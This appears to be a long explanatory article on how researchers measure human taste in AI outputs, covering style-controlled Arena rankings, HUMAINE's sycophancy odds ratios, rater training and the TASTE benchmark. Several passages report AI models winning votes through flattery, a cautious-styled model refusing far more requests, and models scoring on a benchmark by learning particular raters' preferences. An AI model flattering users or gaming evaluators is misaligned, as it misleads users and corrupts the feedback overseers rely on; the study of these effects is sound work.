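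Researchers need more votes for close pairs. If 60% of people prefer one style, it takes about 100 votes to distinguish that majority clearly from an even split. If 88% prefer it, about ten are enough. Ghosh and colleagues recommend favouring pairs with high separability, but their measure doesn't show whether two texts differ in style or in content. To study taste, it would be better to keep the content the same and make the styles very different, for example by writing a very warm and a very dry version of the same explanation.

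### When a change of style changes the substance

Even deliberate rewriting can change more than the style. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, the answers became shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of the requests, up from 3.5%. So raters who compared a cautious answer with an assertive one were often comparing different content as well.

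Some qualities, such as clarity, belong to both style and substance. Suppose two medicine leaflets give the same correct dose, one in its first sentence and the other in the middle of a long paragraph. Some patients would miss the dose in the second leaflet. If a researcher treats clarity as style, part of the preference for the first leaflet comes from how well it informs patients, but matching the leaflets on clarity would leave out something that many people value in good prose. TasteBench's standard for technical items includes correctness, so even a perfectly balanced set of those pairs would not isolate style.

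Results also depend on where the texts come from. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a method of scoring stories with AI that picked the better story in 94% of pairs when AI had written both, but in only 54% when one story was by a human. All the texts in WritingPreferenceBench are by AI models, so a system that does well on it might still judge human writing poorly.

In ordinary use, replies differ in correctness, length and style at once. A person may strongly prefer dry prose when two replies are equally accurate, yet choose even a very warm reply over a dry one that contains an error. Matched pairs would reveal the preference for dry prose but not how rarely it determines the person's choice in ordinary use. To measure that, a researcher needs votes on unmatched replies.

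## Adjusting votes statistically for length, flattery and other features

Public voting sites collect large numbers of votes on unmatched replies, and analysts can use these votes to estimate how much each difference between the replies affected how people voted.

### Adding features to the Bradley–Terry model

The adjusted version of the Bradley–Terry model adds a term for each measured feature to the difference in the models' strengths:

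log-odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is the difference between the two replies on the first feature, such as length, and γ₁ is that feature's weight, which is the same for every voter. The feature's odds ratio is exp(γ₁). Analysts fit the strengths and weights together, and the adjusted strengths estimate how the models would do if their replies did not differ on the measured features.

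Suppose two invented models, Oak and Reed, meet in 1,000 comparisons, and Oak usually writes more:

| | Comparisons | Oak's wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Oak's reply is longer** | 800 | 520 (65%) |
| **Reed's reply is longer** | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| **All** | 1,000 | 610 (61%) |

Let *s* be Oak's lead in strength, and let *z* be +1 when Oak's reply is longer and −1 when Reed's is. The fit then has to satisfy

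s + γ = ln(65/35) = 0.62

s − γ = ln(45/55) = −0.20

which gives s = 0.21 and γ = 0.41. With replies of equal length, Oak would win 55% of the votes instead of 61%. On the scale where 400 points means odds of ten to one, its lead shrinks from 78 points to 36.

The calculation depends on the 200 comparisons in which Reed's reply was longer. If Oak's reply had been longer every time, we could estimate only the combined effect of strength and length, 0.62, and any split between the two would fit the votes equally well.

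### Style control on Arena

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is the best-known site to make this adjustment, which it calls "style control". *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, introduced four features: length in tokens (the word pieces that language models process) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the replies by their sum. A reply of 520 tokens and one of 500 therefore differ by only 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. After normalising these differences, they obtained the following weights:

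| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All four** | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| **Formatting only** | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| **Length only** | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, the weight for length means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28, raising an even chance to 56%. Adding length to the fit reduced the weights for formatting by about half to three quarters, presumably because heavily formatted replies also tend to be long.

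Some models moved a long way in the ranking:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok-2-mini** | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length did, even though the formatting weights are smaller. How far a model moves depends on both the weights and how unusual its replies are. When length is left out of the fit, the formatting weights include some of length's effect.

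These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Style control has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a newer voting site that uses the same four features. LMArena (2025) found the weights fairly stable in votes from April to July of that year. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the unadjusted search ranking the default in August 2025, after noticing that style affected search votes differently.

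In May 2026, Arena added two terms that describe the circumstances of a comparison rather than the replies. It had started turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. In these comparisons, the model on the left had an advantage, and so did a model from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Adjusting for position is easy to defend because appearing on the left doesn't make a reply better. A model may really write better replies when it continues a conversation in a familiar style, but which model came before it is luck, so a ranking shouldn't reward that advantage either.

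### Tone and waiting time

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to Arena's four features. An AI model sorted each chatbot's tone into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of +0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043. The number of emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

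In the raw votes, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects which models wrote the replies and how long they were. Very negative replies also beat mildly negative ones, 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for abuse, with requests like "Roast me". In those conversations a nasty tone is part of the task, so an analyst who adjusts for tone also removes some of the credit for doing what the user asked.

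Waiting time can also affect votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long each reply took to load. People tended to prefer the slower reply, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. When the researchers adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh.

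Adjusting for waiting time is fair if the wait itself impressed people. But reasoning takes time and can also improve the answer, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder requests, so at least some of the extra time seems to have improved the answers.

The results also depend on which features are measured and who votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a site backed by the French government. The paper adds readability, vocabulary and sentence structure to length and formatting, and finds that many of these features' associations with votes overlap. The two most stable associations were with bold text and a varied vocabulary. Bold had the smallest of the four weights in the LMSYS analysis, which did not measure vocabulary.

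### HUMAINE's odds ratios

Prolific applies the same kind of adjustment to 49,383 HUMAINE votes, using features scored by AI. "Substance" here means how well a reply achieved the user's goal, and sycophancy is flattery or ungrounded praise. The odds ratios are per standard deviation of the difference between the two replies:

| Feature | Pooled | Model strength held fixed | Resulting chance in an even contest |
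|---|---|---|---|
| **Substance** | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| **Sycophancy** | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| **Length** | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures do not account for which models wrote the replies. For the second column, Prolific added each model's strength to the fit so that an odds ratio reflects differences between replies rather than the models' overall strength.

Prolific and Arena probably measured different things, which could explain why longer replies won more often on Arena but length made little difference on Prolific. An odds ratio near 1 means the wordier reply wins about half the time, yet Prolific reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier reply. Most pairs must therefore have received the same score, which would hardly ever happen with a word count. The AI was probably giving a rough rating of verbosity instead, and people could easily like long replies but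 dislike padded ones.

### The 60% of sycophancy's effect

Prolific says that about 60% of sycophancy's pooled effect is an artefact of differences between models. The figure comes from the logarithms of the odds ratios, because effects add up on that scale:

ln 1.33 = 0.285

ln 1.12 = 0.113

1 − 0.113 / 0.285 = 0.60

The confidence interval for the 1.12 is 1.10 to 1.15, which by itself allows a range of 51% to 67%. The same calculation removes 38% of the effect of substance, presumably because stronger models also tend to achieve the user's goal more often.

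The arithmetic is right, but Prolific attributes the 60% to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, which would have the opposite effect. If flattering replies came mostly from weak models, they would often lose because of those models' other faults, and holding model strength fixed would raise the odds ratio for flattery. Instead it fell. Unless the two estimates differ in some other way, the more flattering models must on the whole have won more.

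Noise in the AI's scores could also account for part of the 60% fall. Suppose that real differences in flattery have a variance of 2, half from differences between models and half from differences between replies by the same model, and that scoring errors add a variance of 1. In the pooled comparison, two thirds of the variation in scores is real. Holding the models fixed removes the differences between them but not the scoring errors, so only half of the remaining variation is real. The estimated effect would then shrink by about a quarter even if flattery influenced voters equally in both comparisons.

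### The 2.49-to-1 count and the taste board

Prolific also compared the number of taste wins, which can't be due to length or flattery, with the number of "cheap wins", in which the less effective reply wins and is longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumber cheap wins 2.49 to 1, so they make up 71% of the two combined.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that substance matters 2.49 times as much as flattery. The count doesn't hold model strength fixed, and some pairs of replies allow only one kind of win. Only a taste win is possible when the replies are equally long and equally flattering, and only a cheap win is possible when the more effective reply is shorter but more flattering. The ratio therefore depends partly on how often each kind of pair comes up.

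Prolific's "taste board" ranks the models after removing the estimated effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence. Its correlation with the ordinary HUMAINE ranking is 0.99. If that figure is Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure for comparing two rankings, the 51 models typically shifted by about two places. Some models moved more. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth.

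Prolific says the correlation is high because the models that rely on flattery were already near the bottom. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in sycophancy's odds ratio. A simpler explanation is that the adjustment is small. A model whose replies were one standard deviation more flattering than its opponents' would lose only 0.11 in log-odds, or about 20 points. That is enough to change places with a close rival, but not to fall from the top of the table to the bottom.

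Prolific points out that flattery can still do harm in training even when the ranking is stable. If every developer rewarded flattery a little, all the models could become more flattering while their relative positions stayed the same. Prolific warns that a developer who trains on the pooled votes would be rewarding flattery at more than double its real effect. That may be too pessimistic, since a reward model also takes in the rest of the reply and can learn that substance wins votes. But even the smaller odds ratio of 1.12 would push a system in training somewhat toward flattery.

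### Finding the features without listing them first

An analyst can adjust only for features that somebody has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead search for the features in the data, in three steps:

1. Software turns each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair.
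2. An AI model reads five pairs on which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the replies, for example "uses emojis". Another AI model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature's values.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning when the difference in word count stays the same.

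Before the first step, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. They then analysed seven datasets, including votes from Arena and from Reddit. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Arena** | Has headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
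| **Arena** | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| **Community Alignment** | Gives practical steps, not advice on mindset | +17 points |
| **Community Alignment** | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| **PRISM** | Asserts firm opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| **PRISM** | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| **Reddit** | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

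The raters in Community Alignment were mostly in the political centre or on the left, and the researchers doubt that they disliked sustainability itself. The researchers looked at the conversations and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to mark down any mention of it, even in replies to people who had asked about it.

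The regression also has no term for model strength, so its figures are more like HUMAINE's pooled odds ratios than the smaller ones. Some of the 19 points for formatting may be due to the strength of models that happened to format heavily. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure any of the features caused the choices.

Some evidence suggests that the features matter to raters. In Community Alignment, some raters explained their choices in writing, and an AI judge matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features. Across the datasets, the features alone predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing gets 0.5. A reward model given the full text reached 0.766, so the features missed about a third of its improvement over guessing.

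The first two steps don't use the votes, so a researcher can run them before paying any raters. Movva and colleagues use these steps to find a dataset's "measurable preferences", meaning the qualities on which its paired replies differ. PRISM's replies come from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies to each request, with instructions to express diverse values. These replies therefore differ more in content and less in style, so choices between them reveal less about taste.

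### Relabelling and removing votes

Arena's voters disliked refusals so much that they often chose a harmful reply over a refusal. Movva and colleagues switched the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest such pairs, so that the refusal counted as the winner, and trained a small reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Changes in its other test scores were within the margin of error.

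Switching labels also changed the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

In a separate check, the researchers removed every pair in which either reply refused, which was 8.8% of the data. Voters still preferred sexual content to replies that avoided it by the same margin, so the preference wasn't just a dislike of refusals.

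Removing pairs leaves fewer votes, but the remaining ones are still what people chose. Switching labels records the opposite of what they chose, because the choice was wrong by the researchers' standard. That is a sensible way to build a safer model, but anyone studying the voters' taste should use the original labels.

### Length as a confound or a means

The votes on Oak and Reed could be explained in two ways. Length itself may impress voters, who would have liked Oak's replies just as much if the extra words had been padding. Length is then a confound, and 55% is the fairer estimate of how often Oak deserves to win. Alternatively, voters may pay no attention to length, but Oak's replies are longer when they contain more information, such as a side effect that Reed's reply left out. In that case the extra length comes from being thorough, so the adjustment wrongly removes more than half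 of Oak's lead, and 61% is the right estimate.

Both explanations would produce the same table of votes, so no calculation on the table can show which is true. LMSYS acknowledges this limit. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better, and says it hopes to run randomised trials.

Other features can also make an answer either look better or be more useful. *MedArena* (2026) adjusts doctors' votes on medical answers for length, headers, lists, bold text and the presence of citations. A doctor may prefer an answer with citations because they look impressive, or because they make its claims easier to check. In the second case, treating citations as style removes something useful from the answer's score.

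*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs that researchers had generated to differ in quality. The better output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a regression could hardly separate length from quality. The researchers therefore had the outputs rewritten to reverse the difference in length, and the same people judged them again. They caution that even this can't isolate a bias towards length, because the rewriting may also have changed the quality, and a longer output may contain more useful analysis.

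When the outputs are already fixed, analysts can measure thoroughness separately and include it in the statistical model alongside length. If long replies win only because they cover more, the weight for length should fall towards zero. This approach is sound if the measure of thoroughness is good.

### AI judges as measuring instruments

HUMAINE's measures come from an AI model, which is partly why Prolific calls the taste board experimental. Prolific deliberately left out the qualities that participants had rated themselves, which avoids using one of a person's answers to explain another. But people and AI judges can share a bias. If both mistake a confident tone for competence, the judge will give a confident reply a high score for substance, people will vote for it, and the odds ratio of 1.28 will include some of the effect of confidence that the adjustment was meant to remove.

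The sycophancy score can be wrong for a different reason, which is that a judge could mistake comfort for flattery. Someone who has just lost a parent may need to hear that they did all they could. If the judge scored such a reply as flattery, a vote for it would count towards the effect of sycophancy, even though the person wanted comfort. Experts could check for both problems by scoring a sample of conversations for correctness and unearned praise without seeing the votes or the AI's scores.

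### Estimated quality and stable taste

The adjusted score estimates how often people in general would choose a model if its replies matched its opponents' on the chosen features. Even with perfect measurements, it would not measure stable taste. The adjustment removes the surface features from the sum in the first section and keeps substance, along with any shared taste that the features don't capture. Personal taste mostly averages out across voters. A user who has chosen flattering replies for years has a stable taste for flattery, but the taste board is designed to remove the influence of that taste.

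Prolific treats a feature as a distraction if it wins votes, has almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal and keeps its effect after adjustment for that goal. Sycophancy passes this test, since its correlation with achieving the goal is only 0.04. But dry prose or an elegant turn of phrase could also pass if raters like it, because neither need affect whether the reply solved the problem. The test can therefore identify what to exclude from a measure of effectiveness, but using it to clean data about taste could remove the preferences the data is meant to capture.

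For a study of taste, the feature weights are often more useful than the adjusted ranking. Arena's weight for bold text shows how much voters like it on average, unless the weight reflects some other feature that tends to appear with bold text. The weight stayed stable over a few months, but individual voters could have changed their minds in opposite directions without moving the average. The average also doesn't show whether some voters like bold text while others dislike it.

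Movva and colleagues gave each rater in Community Alignment a separate weight for each feature. Raters differed most over paragraphs and bulleted lists. Paragraphs were the least popular feature in the dataset, yet an estimated 18% of raters preferred them. Adjusting a rater's weight for this feature alone, using 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by 1.1 points of AUC. This small gain shows that the preference recurred across different requests, but not that it would last for months.

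## Choosing and preparing the people who rate

Adjusting votes doesn't change who casts them. Some developers choose and prepare the raters instead. They recruit experts, teach them a rubric (a written standard for scoring), let them discuss their verdicts, and keep only the labels that raters feel sure of or agree on. These steps should affect noise and taste in different ways:

| Step | Rater noise | Shared taste | Personal taste |
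|---|---|---|---|
| **Recruit experts** | Falls if they read more carefully | The profession's taste replaces the public's | Varies less if they all trained alike |
| **Teach a rubric** | Falls, because raters interpret the criteria alike | Moves towards the rubric | Matters less while raters follow the rubric |
| **Discuss** | Falls as raters correct misreadings | May grow, through persuasion or deference | May shrink for the same reasons |
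| **Keep confident labels** | Falls as guesses drop out | Probably makes up more of what remains | Survives where the rater is sure of it |
| **Keep agreed labels** | Falls, though some lucky matches remain | Looks stronger than it is | Mostly disappears |

### Expert and public readers

The best evidence on the first step comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Writers from leading American creative-writing (MFA) programmes and AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated members of the public compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. In the first round, the AI models, all long out of date, worked from instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers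 fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

| Writing quality | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted AI: odds ratio** | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| **Prompted AI: chance of winning** | about 27% | about 57% |
| **Prompted AI: agreement between readers (kappa)** | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| **Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio** | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| **Fine-tuned AI: chance of winning** | 58% | 70% |
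| **Fine-tuned AI: agreement between readers (kappa)** | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread because they apparently compare the odds that the AI excerpt wins with the odds that the human one wins, which counts the same preference twice. A 58% chance means odds of 1.38 to 1, and the published 1.87 is roughly the square of that. Working backwards from the published ratios gives the 27% and 57% for prompted AI. The researchers describe the experts' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but on this reading the experts chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one.

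The two groups still clearly disagreed about prompted AI. The experts also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, so their votes contained more shared taste, less noise, or both. The researchers attributed the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, which is plausible, but they would have needed repeated comparisons to rule out noise.

Some of the experts' agreement may have come from recognising AI prose. Before fine-tuning, they tended to reject excerpts that a detection program rated as AI-like, while general readers were much less sensitive to this. After fine-tuning, the program flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts, yet the experts agreed even more about quality, so recognising AI prose can't have been the only reason they agreed.

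Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report on what seem to be the same 28 experts, along with 131 lay judges, so their figures don't independently confirm the earlier ones. They say the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and 38% after. The first figure is higher than the 73% implied above, possibly because it counts majority verdicts instead of single votes. In explaining their choices, lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) describes a similar division over very short Spanish stories, with occasional readers focusing on readability and entertainment.

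Other comparisons look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five datasets with 101 readers. Lay readers preferred the AI text 57.6% of the time in one dataset, while critics preferred it 13% and 2% of the time in two others. But the lay readers compared a small model's writing with that of average writers, while the critics compared AI text with work by the novelist Patricio Pron or stories from *The New Yorker*. The paper also modelled each reader's preferences from 17 features of the texts and found two groups, one mostly lay and one mostly expert. Because each dataset had its own readers and texts, differences between the texts could explain some of that grouping. The paper concludes that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results support this conclusion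 better, because their texts don't differ between the groups in the same way.

Beliefs about AI can also influence raters when nobody tells them who made a work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated five poems by humans and five by AI, then guessed who had written each. People rated the AI poems higher overall. But for every extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a human had written it. The researchers also analysed an online test with 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI. Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. A panel from a profession that dislikes AI might therefore choose differently from the public for reasons unrelated to expertise.

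### Whose liking should count

Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with expert ratings, argues against relying on the public. It says that Arena's voters skim two replies for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis. When it checked 500 of their votes, it disagreed with 52%.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Random picks would also disagree with Surge AI about half the time, so taken literally the voters did no better than chance at finding the reply it preferred. Yet Arena's voters consistently favour some models over others, so perhaps the 500 pairs were unusually close, or ties counted as disagreements. In Surge AI's two main examples, voters rewarded factual errors, one about when Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* and the other a claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch one. These examples are a good reason to have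 somebody check substance, but they don't show that experts have better taste in prose.

To collect judgments of taste, Surge AI has poets and other published writers compare AI-generated texts. In Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, Nick Heiner, its head of training environments, acknowledges that much depends on the company's own decisions. Staff choose the experts, write their instructions and decide whose votes get more weight, so the result also reflects the taste of the people running the project. Surge AI and Contra, the network that supplied the ten designers in the designer dataset, both earn money when developers decide they need experts. Contra's chief executive says creative professionals can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for such work.

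The argument for having the public rate outputs is that a product exists to serve its users. If tired parents like plain bedtime stories, an app that writes them has little reason to follow the preferences of MFA graduates. The blogger Sean Goedecke suggests that users might prefer showy answers when they are only comparing replies. He adds that people trying to debug code or design a system will end up using whichever model helps them do it fastest. His second point is a reason to watch what users do over time, which doesn't require replacing them with experts.

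Experts could still be useful if they notice early what users will tire of later. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem, while the users who tried the model seemed happy. A researcher could test whether experts regularly notice such problems first by having experts and users rate the same outputs on the first day, then comparing how well each group's ratings predict the users' ratings a month later. If the experts' ratings predict no better than the users' own, the experts' choices may still suit a literary magazine, but they are a poor guide to what the app's users will like.

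### How preparation changes choices

Preparing raters can change their choices without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). Players lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths.

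Reasonable ways to compare paths include *partial return*, the points scored along the path, and *regret*, how far the moves fall short of the best ones available. Suppose the car starts eight moves from the goal. Path A drives two moves away from the goal to collect a coin, and path B drives two moves towards the goal.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| **Points on the path** | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 |
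| **Moves left to the goal** | 10 | 6 |
| **Best possible final score** | −1 + 50 − 10 = 39 | −2 + 50 − 6 = 42 |
| **Regret** (42 minus the row above) | 3 | 0 |

Path A is ahead by 1 on points but behind by 3 on regret. Under the Bradley–Terry model's logistic function, someone who judges by points has a 73% chance of choosing A, and someone who judges by regret has a 5% chance, even though both value coins and the goal equally.

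The researchers tried to move participants towards one method or the other, and compared them with participants who had no such guidance:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Displayed the relevant number beside each path** | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| **Taught people the method** | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
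| **Taught it in one game, tested it in another** | 10 | Clear shift | No meaningful shift |
| **Changed only the question** | 9 | Small shift | Too small to distinguish from chance |

In the last experiment, the ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were which path had better immediate outcomes and which reflected better decision-making. In another version of the game, with random teleports, one wording moved people towards a method the researchers had not intended. The researchers suspect that people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game, which would explain the failed shift in the third row.

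The groups are small, and judging paths by a published list of points is very different from judging poems. The experiments did not test taste, since the researchers had told everyone what to value. But they do show that raters with the same values can give different answers because of their training or the form. An analyst who assumes raters use one method when they use another could draw the wrong conclusion about those values. The problem is harder with poems because there is no list of points to check the answers against.

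### Whether training reveals taste or installs it

A rubric can help raters notice something, such as a stock phrase, that they then dislike for their own reasons. This is close to what Hume meant by practice. A rubric can also just tell them what to reward, in which case they may be learning the kind of code that Bourdieu described. Raters who share a rubric will probably agree more either way, so higher agreement after training doesn't show which happened.

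A researcher could test whether training changes raters' taste or only gives them instructions to follow by assigning different rubrics at random. Suppose raters choose dry prose over warm prose 50% of the time before any training. Half of them then learn a rubric that rewards dryness, and the rest learn one that rewards warmth. While using the rubrics, the first group chooses dry prose 80% of the time and the second group 30%. A month later, everyone judges new pairs without a rubric. If the groups now choose dry prose 52% and 48% of the time, they had mostly been following instructions. If the figures are 70% and 35%, the training has changed their taste, or at least what they notice.

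The same experiment could show whether personal taste still affects ratings after the training. It does to some extent if the people in each group who most liked dry prose at the start still choose it most often under the rubric. If raters' earlier choices don't predict their later ones, the ratings mainly reflect the rubric.

In the driving game study, people who had learned to count points carried the habit into a new game, which suggests that training can outlast the task it was for. But both games were part of the same study, so the result doesn't show whether the habit would last a month. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would shape an AI system. Such raters are stating what they think the system should learn, which may differ from what they like.

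### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark Anthropic published in August, tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It combines expert raters, a rubric, discussion and a filter for confident labels. It shares its name with the designer dataset but measures research judgement, so it is useful here as an example of method, not as evidence about aesthetic taste.

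Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. The researchers recruited ten people with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, in three stages:

1. Each person scored the proposals alone, taking 90 minutes for five questions. A score of 1 meant typical AI output and a 5 meant the level of an experienced full-time researcher. They also marked their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.
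2. They discussed their disagreements in pairs, for an hour per five questions.
3. They revised their scores and confidence.

This comes to about ten minutes per proposal. The researchers then compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. This is a sensible precaution, since two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other.

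| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 56% | 46% |
| **Medium** | 49% | 42% |
| **Strong** | 59% | 68% |
| **All** | 53% | 49% |

The researchers say that discussion combined with the confidence filter raised agreement from 53% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The filter alone raised it to 59%. Discussion alone didn't raise it, since agreement across all labels fell slightly after discussion. The other 9 points appear only when the two are combined, and they rest on about 70 comparisons before discussion and 60 after, so a gap of that size could have arisen by chance.

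If the gain is real, discussion may have improved people's judgements or their sense of which judgements to trust. Someone who finds that a well-informed colleague disagrees might keep their preference but lower their confidence to medium. That would raise agreement among the strong labels and lower it among the others, as in the table. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each strong-confidence score with the discussion partner's score from before the discussion. This gave only 57% agreement, so the benefit probably didn't come from pooling two opinions.

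The recorded discussions show what people disagreed about. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| **Different expectations about how AI systems or techniques behave** | 23% |
| **Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty** | 21% |
| **One person misread the proposal** | 17% |
| **One person didn't know of earlier work** | 9% |
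| **Confusing text** | 6% |
| **Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question** | 5% |
| **Other** | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and missing knowledge account for about a third of the disagreements, and raters can resolve many of these by talking, without changing what anyone values. Disagreements about how much weight to give each quality are the closest of these to personal taste. For example, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step and the other found it unoriginal. They understood each other and agreed to disagree, which is useful for recording taste because a panel that had to reach a single verdict would have lost that difference.

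### From 68% agreement to 92 pairs

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a preference only if one person had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The two-point rule raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question, though on only 18 comparisons, and from 64% to 79% for proposals answering different questions. The filtering left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

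They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83%. They think the 77% is slightly too low, because people use the five-point scale differently. It could also be too high, since they tested their filters on the same data. Dropping different pairs to meet the ten-appearance limit would have given estimates from 70% to 82%.

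Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of 19 AI models. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best of 19 guessers could easily come close to 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it did more than guess. Its 60% isn't comparable with the researchers' 53% before discussion, because the 53% comes from all the pairs, including the close ones that the filters later removed.

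The filters also concentrated the benchmark on a few people's preferences. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so two of the ten researchers account for 71%. Four supplied none. When the AI models were given examples of the researchers' earlier scores, some looked for the techniques each person tended to like. Baig and colleagues consider this a flawed shortcut, which it is for general research judgement, but a model could do well on this benchmark by learning those two people's preferences.

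Even perfect agreement would not prove that the preferred proposals are better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether AI models anticipate the research a community goes on to do, and warns that matching the community's choices doesn't imply higher quality. Testing the proposals themselves would require carrying out the research.

### Agreement by construction

Baig and colleagues filtered on one person's confidence and scores, then checked the result against other people. Many dataset builders instead keep a pair only if its raters agree, which guarantees higher agreement even if the raters chose at random. If three people choose by flipping coins, they will all pick the same output on about a quarter of the pairs. A researcher who keeps only those pairs can report 100% agreement, but a fourth person would match the labels only about half the time.

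One filter in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) keeps a question only when every AI judge picks the labelled answer, so the judges always agree on the questions that remain. In a separate human review, 170 of 172 clear judgements matched the label, but the reviewers learned the outcome before judging. Their agreement shows that the labels make sense in hindsight, but not that people would have made the same choices without knowing the outcome.

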